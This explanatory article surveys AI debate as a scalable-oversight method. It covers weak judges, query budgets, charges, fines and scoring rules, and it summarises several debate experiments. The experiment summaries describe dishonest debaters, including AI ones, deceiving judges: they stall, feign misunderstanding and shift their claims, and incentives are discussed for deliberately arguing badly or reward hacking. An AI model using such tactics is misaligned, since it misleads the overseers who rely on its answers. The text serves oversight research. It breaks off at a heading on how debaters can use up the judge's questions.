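# AI debate before a weak judge who can ask only a few questions

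## A weak judge, two strong debaters and a few questions

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two of them argue before a judge who knows less, or reasons less well, than they do. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Each debater earns its reward by persuading the judge, and in most designs the two defend opposite answers to the same question. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Some designs also let the judge check things before deciding, for instance by questioning a debater or looking up a fact. Each check is called a query, and the judge usually gets only a few.

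In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI agents by having them play a debate game against copies of themselves, with a human picking the winner. They tested a toy version in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels.

### Why add an opponent, and why ration the judge

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good answers, which makes the rewarded behaviour more common. This becomes a problem when whoever gives the rewards cannot tell good work from work that merely looks good. In *Writeup*, an account of debates between people that OpenAI ran in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist little reason to be right.

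Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the more current example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and build its paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge the full output directly. A second AI of similar ability, rewarded for finding faults, can search for the problem and show the judge where it is.

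Irving and colleagues illustrate this narrowing with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Nobody mentions Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer, because the debate follows a single line of argument until it reaches a point the judge can settle. A judge who stopped one statement early would have chosen Alaska. The scheme also depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question.

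To find out what the opponent adds, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time. They meant consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, where people rate a model's output and nobody argues back. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

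Judging a debate still takes time, even when each debater has an opponent. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the judge's queries because human time is typically among the most expensive resources in the process. The problem is worse for long tasks. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), which makes getting fast human judgements hopelessly impractical. They expect AI judges to do much of this work.

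Experimenters have their own reason to limit the judge's questions. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the debaters had read a science-fiction story and the judge had not. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, so one round revealed at most 1.8% of a story. After about 55 such rounds with no repeated quotes, the judge would have read the whole story, the debaters would have lost their advantage, and the experiment would no longer have tested oversight.

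### One episode from start to finish

Marcellino (2026), in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, staged debates about invented continents so that no judge could know the answers from elsewhere. One question was whether the Keth Blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. Both debaters, copies of one AI model, had a page-long description of the continent that supports "strengthened", but the judge did not have it.

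One debater had to defend the true answer and the other the false one. The honest debater opened by arguing that the blockade had pushed the Compact into iron smelting, that iron output had overtaken the old bronze output by Year 6, and that the Confederacy had lost 60% of its toll revenue. The dishonest debater called the switch to iron a desperate response to the loss of imported tin, described iron as an inferior substitute, and stressed that the Confederacy still held the mountain passes. Neither case looks absurd to someone who has not read the page.

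Each side made three statements. The judge could then ask a separate model, which had the page, a set number of questions, each about whether the text supported a claim from the debate. The model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed", and the judge then picked a winner.

Marcellino did not train the models on the verdicts, whereas in debate training the verdict becomes the debaters' reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters this way in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind paper behind the Brown-Cohen and Kenton post. The first debater proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the second attacks that solution instead of defending a rival one. A weaker AI judge, which stays fixed throughout training, is sampled eight times on each debate. If six of the eight votes go to the first debater, it receives 0.75 and its opponent 0.25,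 so whatever one side gains the other loses.

Michael and colleagues, who worked with human judges, scored the judge as well. Their judge starts by stating a credence, which is the probability the judge gives to an answer. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the debaters take turns. On each turn the judge may ask questions or comment, reports an updated credence that the debaters can see, and decides whether to continue. The judge sees the latest speeches only after both debaters have submitted them, because the dishonest debater often takes longer to write and the delay would reveal which one is dishonest.

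The judge's score is logarithmic in its final credence in the true answer, minus 0.05 for each time it chose to continue. Each debater's score depends on the judge's final credence in that debater's answer, with no penalty for length. If there were one, a debater who expected to lose could gain by losing sooner, perhaps by arguing worse.

### What the judge lacks

The judges in the story debates lack information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of gap with AI debaters, and describes its weaker models as lacking the text but otherwise just as capable. More reading would remove this disadvantage, so unlimited rounds would remove it too.

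More reading may do little for a judge who reasons less well than the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in areas such as mathematics and logic where the judge sees everything the debaters see, and used a weaker model as judge to create a gap in ability. Such a judge can see every step of a calculation and still not notice which one is wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also withheld no document from the judges. Their debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their judges were either people without expertise in the subject or AI models that score lower on standard benchmarks. Carro, Mester and colleagues concede that benchmark scores are a limited measure of the gap, but prefer them because they capture a broader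 range of abilities than access to one hidden text.

A lack of time is a handicap in itself. Michael and colleagues drew the reading questions for their story debates from a set that most of five readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story, and that every reader without a time limit got right. Barnes and colleagues limited the judging time, giving judges at most ten minutes to read a debate and decide, and set a target of more than 90% correct verdicts.

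Real supervisors will probably suffer from all of these at once, so it is useful to vary them separately. Marcellino did this for two of them. One judge was another copy of the debaters' 70-billion-parameter model (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model) and lacked only the page about the continent. The other was an 8-billion-parameter model, which lacked the page and was also less capable. A query can give either judge a missing fact, but the weaker judge still has to pick a fact worth asking about and work out what the reply implies.

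### What the judge can query

A clarifying question is a question the judge asks a debater. In what Khan and colleagues call interactive debate, the judge may make a statement after each round. The statement can single out a sub-problem, ask what a claim means, or direct a question to either side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instructs its AI judge to "Request clarification on ambiguous assertions" and to ask the debaters to support their key claims with specific evidence.

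The debater who answers a question has a stake in the verdict. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or objected that they were too vague to answer. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what varying density meant, then added a new question to regain control of the discussion. When the experimenters tried to get debaters to commit to precise claims, the dishonest side claimed to have meant whatever was most convenient at the time. It is therefore best for the judge to treat a reply to a clarifying question as one more argument, which can still be useful, especially if the opponent can attack it.

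A fact oracle is a source outside the debate that answers the judge's factual questions. Marcellino's third model served as one. An oracle can be wrong, but its answers are an independent check because it gains nothing from a false verdict and so has no incentive to err in the dishonest side's favour.

The judge can also query the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues study debates with transcripts far too long to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step it claims is wrong. The judge looks up only that step and the entries it depends on. This shows what the debater wrote, but the judge must still work out whether the step is valid, which is feasible only because the step is small.

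Finally, the judge can look at a piece of evidence, such as a passage from the hidden story. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a quotation tool that marks a quote as verified if it matches the story, and told judges to trust only verified quotes. The tool checks the wording independently, but the debater still chooses which passage to show. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it, even when each report is accurate on its own.

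### Budgets, charges and fines

A query budget is the number of queries the judge is allowed. Marcellino's judges had budgets of 0, 1, 2, 5 or, in a smaller test, 20. If there is no penalty for using queries within the budget, the judge has no reason to save them, and once they are gone it can't make another, however important the question.

A per-query charge has no such cliff. It takes a fixed amount from the judge's score for each query or further round, like the 0.05 in the story debates, and the judge may continue for as long as another round seems worth the price. An overspending fine sits between the two. The judge may exceed the budget but pays an extra amount for each query beyond it. If *c* is the charge, *B* the budget, *f* the fine and *k* the number of queries made, the judge's total cost is

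*c* × *k* + *f* × max(0, *k* − *B*).

Suppose the charge is 0.05 per query, the budget is three queries, and the fine is 0.20 for each query over budget. The total penalty is then 0.15 for three queries and 0.65 for five, of which 0.25 is charges and 0.40 is fines. Setting the fine to zero leaves only the per-query charge, while a zero charge with a very large fine effectively makes the budget a strict limit.

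In the debate experiments, the closest equivalent to an overspending fine applies to the debaters. In the Google DeepMind training runs, Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. No published system appears to combine opposed debaters, a fixed query budget, an overspending fine and a wrong-verdict penalty (an amount the judge loses for choosing the false answer). The parts exist separately, so for now we have to reason from simple cases about how they would work together.

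In one such case, the judge starts out considering two possible answers, A and B, equally likely. Each query points to the true answer 70% of the time and to the false one 30%. If the first result points to A, the judge's credence in A should rise from 50% to 70%. If a second, independent result also points to A, it should rise to about 84% (0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09)). If the second result points to B instead, it should return to 50%. The 70% figure is a reasonable model of an imperfect fact oracle but a poor model of a debater's reply, because a debater who knows how much weight the judge gives replies can choose the reply accordingly.

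## Charging the judge for each further round

How much a judge should pay for an answer that moves them from 50% to 70% depends on how the score rewards credence. Michael and colleagues scored their judges with the formula

*S* = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*,

where *p* is the judge's final credence in the true answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Since *p* is at most 1, the best possible score is zero. A judge who ends at 50% scores −1 whichever answer is true. Before charges, a judge who ends at 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, and at 99% the two figures are −0.01 and −6.64. The judging screen showed both possible scores as bars, so judges could see what they stood to lose before they submitted a credence.

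### Why the score uses a logarithm

Scoring the judge by *p* itself would be simpler but would reward exaggeration. Suppose the judge is 70% sure of answer A. Reporting 70% earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while reporting 100% earns 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

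The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. If the judge's real credence in A is *q* and the reported one is *r*, the expected score before charges is

*q* × log₂(*r*) + (1 − *q*) × log₂(1 − *r*).

The slope of this expression in *r* has the same sign as *q*/*r* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* is below *q*, zero when they are equal and negative when *r* is above *q*. The expected score therefore peaks at the honest report, *r* = *q*. The judge who is 70% sure expects a score of −0.88 from reporting 70%. Reporting 90% lowers it to −1.10, which is worse than the −1 for admitting total ignorance by reporting 50%. The charge does not change which report is best, because the number of rounds is already settled when the judge reports a final credence, so the same amount is subtracted whatever the report.

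Michael and colleagues add that judges have no reason to misreport their credences to the debaters during the debate. This is less certain, since those earlier credences aren't scored. A judge who thought that debaters find better quotes when they believe they are losing might pretend to be less convinced.

### What one more answer is worth

A judge is calibrated if 70% of the answers to which they assign 70% credence are true, and likewise at every other level. For a calibrated judge with credence *q*, the expected score before charges is *q* × log₂(*q*) + (1 − *q*) × log₂(1 − *q*). This is the negative of the Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. The entropy is 1 bit at 50% credence, 0.47 bits at 90% and zero at certainty. So if the answer to a question reduces the judge's entropy by 0.1 bits on average, it raises their expected score before charges by 0.1.

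Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed valuing experiments by the information they provide. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that this is a special case of choosing the experiment with the highest expected payoff. A more recent blog post with the same title goes through the argument. If the payoff is smooth, strictly proper and depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what turned out to be true, it has to be a logarithm, up to a change of scale and an added term that the report can't affect. The last condition excludes nothing when there are only two answers, because the credence in one fixes the credence in the other. A two-answer debate can therefore use the logarithm or another proper rule.

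A judge who looks one step ahead should therefore continue if the next answer is worth more than 0.05 bits and stop otherwise. The values below are for a single query that points to the true answer with a known reliability.

| Credence before the query | Reliability of the query | Value in bits | Value after the 0.05 charge | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.119 | +0.069 | ask |
| 50% | 60% | 0.029 | −0.021 | stop |
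| 90% | 70% | 0.044 | −0.006 | stop |

The first value is the drop in entropy from 1 bit at a credence of 50% to 0.881 bits at 70%. The third value is for a judge who starts at 90%. This judge hears support for the favoured answer with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, which raises the credence to about 95%. With probability 0.34 the reply points the other way, and the credence falls to about 79%. Averaged over the two cases, entropy falls from 0.4690 to 0.4255 bits. For a 70% query, the one-step judge stops asking at a credence of about 88%.

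Designers of AI assistants now use much the same rule to decide when an assistant should ask its user a question. In *Value of Information* (2026), the agent estimates how much each possible question would improve its decision, subtracts a fixed penalty per question, and asks the best one if the result is positive. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the agent likewise asks only when asking is better than acting immediately, after subtracting the penalty. But users generally want the assistant to understand them, whereas one of the two debaters wants the judge to get the answer wrong. A real judge therefore has to guess how reliable the next round will be, without being given a figure like the 70% in the table.

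The scoring rule also affects how long a confident judge keeps checking. The main alternative to the logarithm is the quadratic rule, which subtracts the square of (1 − *p*) and is also strictly proper. A 70% query is worth less to a judge who is 90% confident than to one who is 50% confident: 37% as much under the logarithmic rule, and 14% as much under the quadratic rule. If the two rules are scaled to give the same reward for a first query, the logarithmic rule gives a nearly convinced judge more reason to keep checking.

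Economists and computer scientists have studied this effect more generally. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers an expert who must predict a biased coin and can first flip it as often as they like, at a fixed cost per flip. Neyman derives an index of the expert's remaining error under each proper scoring rule and finds the rule that minimizes it. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that when payments are capped, the logarithmic and quadratic rules are each optimal under different assumptions about what the agent can learn. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) studies the question for agents who dislike risk, which probably includes any judge who could score −6.64.

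### Where looking one step ahead misleads

The one-step calculation leaves out what the judge could do after hearing the answer. For the earlier judge at 90%, a 70% query loses 0.0065 bits after the charge. An unfavourable answer would lower the judge's credence to 79%, where a second such query is worth 0.078 bits, or 0.028 after its own charge. The chance of an unfavourable answer is 34%, so the option to follow up adds about 0.0097 bits to the value of the first query. That turns the loss into a gain of about 0.003 bits, so the judge should ask.

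The one-step rule can make the judge stop too early, but not too late. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, Ferguson's textbook chapter on when to stop gathering observations, explains that if asking once more and then stopping is better than stopping now, the judge should continue. But when the one-step comparison favours stopping, a longer plan may still be better. The rule avoids this error if the number of rounds is limited and, once the rule favours stopping, no later observation could make it favour continuing. The judge at 90% doesn't meet the second condition, because an unfavourable answer would make the rule favour another query.

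In simple cases, looking only one step ahead lowers the judge's score only slightly. Suppose a judge starts at 50% and can ask any number of independent queries, each answered with 70% accuracy and each reducing the score by 0.05. Looking one step ahead, the judge stops when one side leads by three answers, at a credence of 93%. This takes 6.4 queries on average and gives an expected score of −0.697. The best plan is to wait for a lead of four, at 97%, which takes 9.3 queries on average and gives an expected score of −0.675. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is based on stopping at a fixed upper or lower level of confidence. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for structuring the reasoning of AI agents, cites the classic result that no other stopping rule with the same error rates needs fewer turns on average than this test. The result assumes that,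 given the true answer, each turn's evidence is independent of the others.

The loss can be much larger when pieces of evidence only make sense together. Suppose a debate turns on whether two characters in a hidden story work for the same side, and each is equally likely to work for either. Learning one character's allegiance leaves the judge at 50%, so that query is worth nothing by itself, and a judge who looks only one step ahead would never ask it. Learning both settles the question, a gain of 1 bit for a total charge of 0.10. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call such signals complements. They call signals substitutes when each loses value as the judge learns the others, and they prove that under the logarithmic score, signals that are independent given the true answer are always substitutes. This result is about average value, so a particular answer can still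 make the next query worth more. For the judge at 90%, a second 70% query is worth 0.041 bits on average, slightly less than the 0.044 for the first, but it is worth 0.078 if the first answer is unfavourable.

Rounds of a debate probably add to each other's value more than independent queries do. An opening statement is hard to weigh until the opponent has answered it, and a rebuttal means little to a judge who hasn't seen the claim it attacks. A judge who stops a story debate after the first round has not seen either debater respond to the other.

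### How people judged under this rule

Michael and colleagues ran their study from February to August 2023. They recruited 19 people, all working for New York University, as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years of training in Jewish legal argument. The researchers paid everyone by the hour and ranked them on leaderboards by average score, so a judge's score affected their rank but not their pay.

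The judges had not read the stories, and in 91% of the debates they started with a credence between 45% and 55%. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn and consultants twice that, so the total limit per round was the same in both formats. In some sessions GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judges were always human. The results of the 413 sessions were as follows.

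| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Correct verdicts | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Bits gained per round | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

Under the study's scoring, a judge who immediately declares 50% scores −1. Human debates were the only format in which judges beat that on average, and the only one in which a round added more to the score than the 0.05 deducted for it. Judges in the other three formats were right between 74% and 80% of the time, but they would have scored higher on average by declaring 50% immediately.

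The charges explain only part of this, since they total at most 0.20 over four rounds. Without them, the human consultancy judges would still have averaged no better than −1.04. Confident mistakes were the bigger problem. A judge who starts at 50% and ends at 95% gains 0.93 bits if right and loses 3.32 if wrong, so one such mistake cancels more than three successes. Dishonest human consultants persuaded their judges 40% of the time.

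The gap between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant, both before (*p* = 0.04) and after (*p* = 0.0487) the researchers account for differences between judges. The comparison was also not fully controlled. The team developed the consultancy format only in June, when participants had already practiced debating for months, which may have favored debate.

With GPT-4, the researchers found no significant difference between the two formats. GPT-4 often repeated itself, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the false answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the true one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and Carro and colleagues have since tested debate with much more capable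 models.

### Stopping too early

In one published debate, the later rounds improved the judge's score by far more than the charges took off. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The true answer was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the false one was that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements, the judge's credence in the true answer fell from 50% to 30%, partly because the judge had overlooked a quote about a cache of arms. It rose to 60% after the second round. In the third, the honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice taken from the Cubans in a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99%. The charges took off at most 0.15, leaving a final score of about −0.16 or slightly better. Stopping after the first round would have given a score of about −1.74. In a consultancy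 on the same question, the judge got the answer wrong.

Other judges did stop that early. Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of every wrong verdict in the human sessions, often giving more than one per session. In 25% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had decided after a single round. In another 8%, the judge had just changed sides and ended the debate at once, so neither debater could respond to the new reasoning. The figures for consultancy were 8% and 4%. These percentages rest on small numbers. Judges were wrong in 16% of 154 debates, or about 25, so the 25% is about six debates. The labels cover only wrong verdicts, so they do not show how often judges stopped after one round and were right.

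Other problems were more common than early stopping. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In consultancies, the most common cause of wrong verdicts (52%) was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. More rounds might help with some of these problems, but a judge who misses a clear argument could miss it again.

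Michael and colleagues suggest that judges stopped, despite the small charge for another round, because reading and judging it takes time and effort, which the formula leaves out. This is plausible for people who are paid by the hour and whose score affects only a leaderboard. If the effort felt like an extra charge of 0.10, even a judge at 50% would turn down a 70% query.

Overconfidence would have the same effect. When judges of human debates ended with at least 95% confidence, they were right 88% of the time. A judge who feels 95% sure values another 70% query at 0.023 bits and stops. If the judge were 88% sure, in line with that accuracy, the same query would be worth 0.051 bits, just enough to cover the charge. An overconfident judge therefore stops too soon and also receives a larger penalty for each mistake.

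The researchers may also have overestimated the value of another round when they set the charge at 0.05. They reasoned that a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if it raised their confidence by only two points. A calibrated judge at 92% does have an expected score 0.067 higher than one at 90%, but a calibrated judge can't expect to move only upwards, because the possible rises and falls have to average out to the present 90%. If the next round will probably take the judge to 92% but has a 5% chance of taking them back to 50%, it is worth only 0.038 bits, which is less than the charge, so the judge should stop. At high confidence, then, a charge of 0.05 discourages more checking than the researchers seem to have intended.

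Michael and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to require at least one more round after the first round and after any change of side. This would affect only judges who were about to stop at those points, and it would guarantee the debaters a chance to reply. The other is to increase the reward for being right. Doubling the logarithmic part of the score without changing the charge would affect the judge's choices in the same way as halving the charge to 0.025, which makes all three queries in the earlier table worth asking. Doubling the whole score, including the charge, would change nothing, because only the ratio between reward and charge matters. A larger reward would do less for an overconfident judge, who underestimates the gain from another round. The compulsory round is safer because it does not depend on the judge's own estimate.

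### Why the debaters pay nothing

A debater's score used the same logarithm as the judge's, but without the charge for each further round. With the charge, a losing debater could gain by arguing badly to end the debate sooner. Honest debaters would have this incentive too, since they are sometimes behind, and the Pashkov debate shows that an honest debater at 30% may be two rounds away from winning.

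Charging only the judge still gives debaters a reason to be brief. They know the judge is charged for each further round, so a debater who wastes one may not get another. It also lets the judge, who knows how uncertain they are, decide when to stop. In the pilot experiments, debates ran until both debaters agreed to end them. They often ended too early because the honest debater, who had read the story, overestimated how convincing their case was to a judge who hadn't.

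This argument applies to charges per round in a debate that the judge can end. The word penalty that Kenton and colleagues imposed on their critic worked differently, because their debates had a fixed number of turns. A losing critic could reduce its penalty by writing less, but could not end the debate by arguing badly.

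## Question limits, fines for overspending and penalties for wrong verdicts

The logarithmic score rewards a judge for every gain in justified confidence. Often, though, a supervisor only needs a decision, such as whether to accept a piece of code. A simpler payoff gives the judge *R* for a right verdict and takes away *W* for a wrong one, however confident the judge was. The per-query charge *c* and the overspending fine (here *F*) still apply, so after *k* queries on a budget of *B* the judge receives

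(*R* if right, −*W* if wrong) − *c* × *k* − *F* × max(0, *k* − *B*).

This formula is a tool for analysis and does not describe a deployed system, but several published environments use some of its terms. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) score a language model on working out which item a shopper means, and penalise it for each question it asks. *ReasoningEconomicsEnv*, a competition entry, gives a model ten maths problems and one token budget for all of them. In *CounterFeint Arena*, a demonstration game, one model writes fraudulent advertisements and another investigates them. In Softmax's game *Tribunal*, an AI prosecutor and an AI defender argue a criminal case before three AI jurors.

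| | Opponents | Right / wrong | Charge | Limit and fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khebour and Krishnaswamy | none | +1 / −1 | 0.1 per question | 3 questions, no fine |
| *ReasoningEconomicsEnv* | none | +1 / −0.1 | 0.05 per tenth of the budget that a problem uses beyond its own tenth | shared token budget; in one mode, a fine of 0.25 per tenth overspent |
| *CounterFeint Arena* | one fraudster | +0.10 to +0.40 / −0.35 or −0.50 | 0.02 per investigation | limited budget, no fine listed |
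| Softmax | two advocates | +1 / −1 | none listed | none listed |

*ReasoningEconomicsEnv* includes every term in the formula but has no debaters, and it limits how much the model thinks rather than how many questions it asks. Debaters do appear in *Tribunal*, but there is no penalty for asking questions. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2026) hold debates about the quality of AI answers under an explicit token budget and check whether the result has settled.

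### When a query can change the verdict

Suppose the judge is 60% confident in answer A and must choose between A and B. If the reply to a query is right 70% of the time, it has a 54% chance of supporting A, which would raise the judge's confidence in A to 78%. Otherwise it supports B, and the judge switches to B with 61% confidence. Either way the judge follows the reply, so the verdict is right 70% of the time instead of 60%.

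The same query doesn't help a judge who is already 80% confident in A, because the verdict is A whether a favourable reply raises that confidence to 90% or an unfavourable one lowers it to 63%. The logarithmic score would still reward asking. It values the query at 0.114 bits for a judge at 60% and 0.077 bits for a judge at 80%, both above the 0.05 charge in the story debates.

With flat rewards, a query has value only if its answer could change the verdict. Suppose each answer is right 70% of the time. If the judge's credence in A is *q*, between 50% and 70%, one query adds 0.7 − *q* to the chance of a correct verdict. Above 70%, one query alone adds nothing. Two queries can still help at 80%, because two unfavourable replies would lower the credence to 42%. The judge asks once, and asks again only if the first reply goes against A, which happens 38% of the time. This plan raises accuracy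 from 80% to 82.6% and takes 1.38 queries on average. At 80%, a judge with only one query left gains nothing by asking and might as well rule immediately.

Flat rewards also give the judge no reason to report how sure they are, so whoever acts on the verdict can't tell a 60% guess from a near certainty.

### What a wrong verdict should cost

For the judge at 60%, the query raises the chance of a right verdict by 10 percentage points. Turning a wrong verdict into a right one earns *R* and avoids losing *W*, so the query is worth 0.1 × (*R* + *W*). The decisions below are for *R* = 1 and *c* = 0.3.

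| Penalty *W* | Budget | Value of the query | Price | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not yet spent | 0.2 | 0.3 | stop |
| 4 | not yet spent | 0.5 | 0.3 | ask |
| 4 | spent, *F* = 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | ask |
| 4 | spent, *F* = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | stop |

The judge starts asking once *W* exceeds 2. Raising the reward to 4 and leaving the penalty at 1 would have the same effect, because only their sum matters to a judge who must pick a side.

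The two kinds of wrong verdict can carry different penalties. *CounterFeint Arena* deducts 0.50 from the investigator's score for approving a fraudulent advertisement and 0.35 for rejecting an honest one. A correct approval earns 0.10 and a correct rejection between 0.30 and 0.40. If a correct rejection earns 0.35, the investigator should reject whenever the probability of fraud is above about 35%. Investigating is most useful near that threshold, where approving and rejecting have similar expected scores. Each investigation loses 0.02, so investigating is worthwhile if one investigation in 42 catches a fraud that would otherwise be approved. A penalty that small hardly discourages investigating, so the budget has to limit the number of investigations.

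### Letting the judge abstain

A judge who could decline to rule, for a payoff of zero, would often decline when the penalty for a wrong verdict is high. If *q* is the probability that the verdict is right, *R* the reward for a right verdict and *W* the penalty for a wrong one, the expected payoff from ruling is *q* × *R* − (1 − *q*) × *W*. This is positive only if *q* exceeds *W* / (*R* + *W*). With *R* = 1 and *W* = 4, the judge should rule only if the verdict has more than an 80% chance of being right.

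The option to abstain changes the value of asking. At *W* = 4, a judge with 60% credence in A who must rule has an expected score of −1 and will accept a charge of 0.3 for a query. If the same judge can abstain, one query gains nothing, because the reply would leave the judge at either 78% in A or 61% in B, and neither is enough to rule on. Two replies in favour of A would raise the credence to 89%, where a verdict has an expected score of 0.45. This happens a third of the time, so the plan is worth 0.15 before query charges. It takes 1.54 queries on average, because the second is needed only if the first supports A. The plan is therefore worthwhile if the charge per query is below about 0.10. At 0.3, the judge should abstain without asking anything.

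So a penalty that makes one judge investigate can make another abstain. Designers can counter this by penalizing abstention too, which is reasonable because somebody else then has to settle the case. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.5, the judge rules when it is more than 70% confident, and a single query at 60% confidence is worth 0.21. *CounterFeint Arena* lets its investigator escalate an advertisement instead of approving or rejecting it, but its published table of rewards doesn't list what escalation earns.

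### Caps, fines and shared budgets

When a judge has a strict limit on questions but no penalty for each one, asking a question only uses up the chance to ask one later. If more speeches are coming anyway and the answer won't affect them, the judge loses nothing by waiting, because the same question will yield the same information later and the judge may have thought of a better one by then. The reason to ask early is that the debaters can respond to the answer. A judge who waits too long loses those responses and may end the debate with questions unused.

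The opposite mistake is to use up the questions before finding out which ones matter. Khebour and Krishnaswamy describe a case with 39 possible items and a limit of three questions. One of their trained systems asked whether the item was on the left or the right, which narrowed the candidates to 20, and then whether it was at the top or the bottom, which narrowed them to ten. It used its last question to ask about left or right again, learned nothing, and guessed wrong. Another system found the item with two better questions.

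Strict caps also cause a problem in training. *ReasoningEconomicsEnv* uses GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. When the cap cuts off every attempt in the same way, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing. The environment therefore has a softer mode for training, in which the model can finish the episode but is penalized for exceeding the cap.

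A small fine won't stop a judge from exceeding the question limit if an extra query is still worth more than its cost. In the earlier table, a fine of 0.1 raises that cost from 0.3 to 0.4, so the judge still makes a query worth 0.5. A small fine works if the designer wants to let important cases run over, but it's a bad way to protect a fixed limit, such as the hours a human expert has available.

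A large fine for exceeding the question limit can also discourage questions within it. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, count every separate request within a message, so that a model can't get around its limit by packing several questions into one. A judge who is unsure how a question will be counted has to consider the risk of a fine. If there's a 10% chance that the last permitted question counts as two, a fine of 3 adds 0.3 to the expected penalty for asking it.

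A 70% query adds at most 20 percentage points of accuracy, and it adds that much only when the judge's credence is 50%. If the price of a query is above 0.2 × (*R* + *W*), the judge therefore never asks under any plan. With *R* = 1, that limit is 0.4 at *W* = 1 and 1.0 at *W* = 4.

Sharing one budget across many cases lets the judge use queries where they help most. Suppose the judge has five queries for ten debates, with a 50% chance of being right in five of them and an 80% chance in the other five. Using one query on each of the 50% debates adds one right verdict on average, while assigning the queries at random adds half of one. But the judge sees the debates in order and has to guess how close the later ones will be. *ReasoningEconomicsEnv* lists both possible mistakes, using too much of the budget early and saving too much for later, and offers a bonus for using about 90% of it. The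 bonus discourages hoarding but also rewards unnecessary work.

Rajput and Vogelstein instead limit the average number of questions per task, so their model may ask many on one task if it asks few on others. Training enforces this with a penalty for asking questions, which rises after each batch of tasks if the model asked more than the allowed average and falls if it asked fewer. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right *c*, but the limit works only over many tasks and doesn't cap the questions on any single task.

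### How debaters can use up the judge's questions

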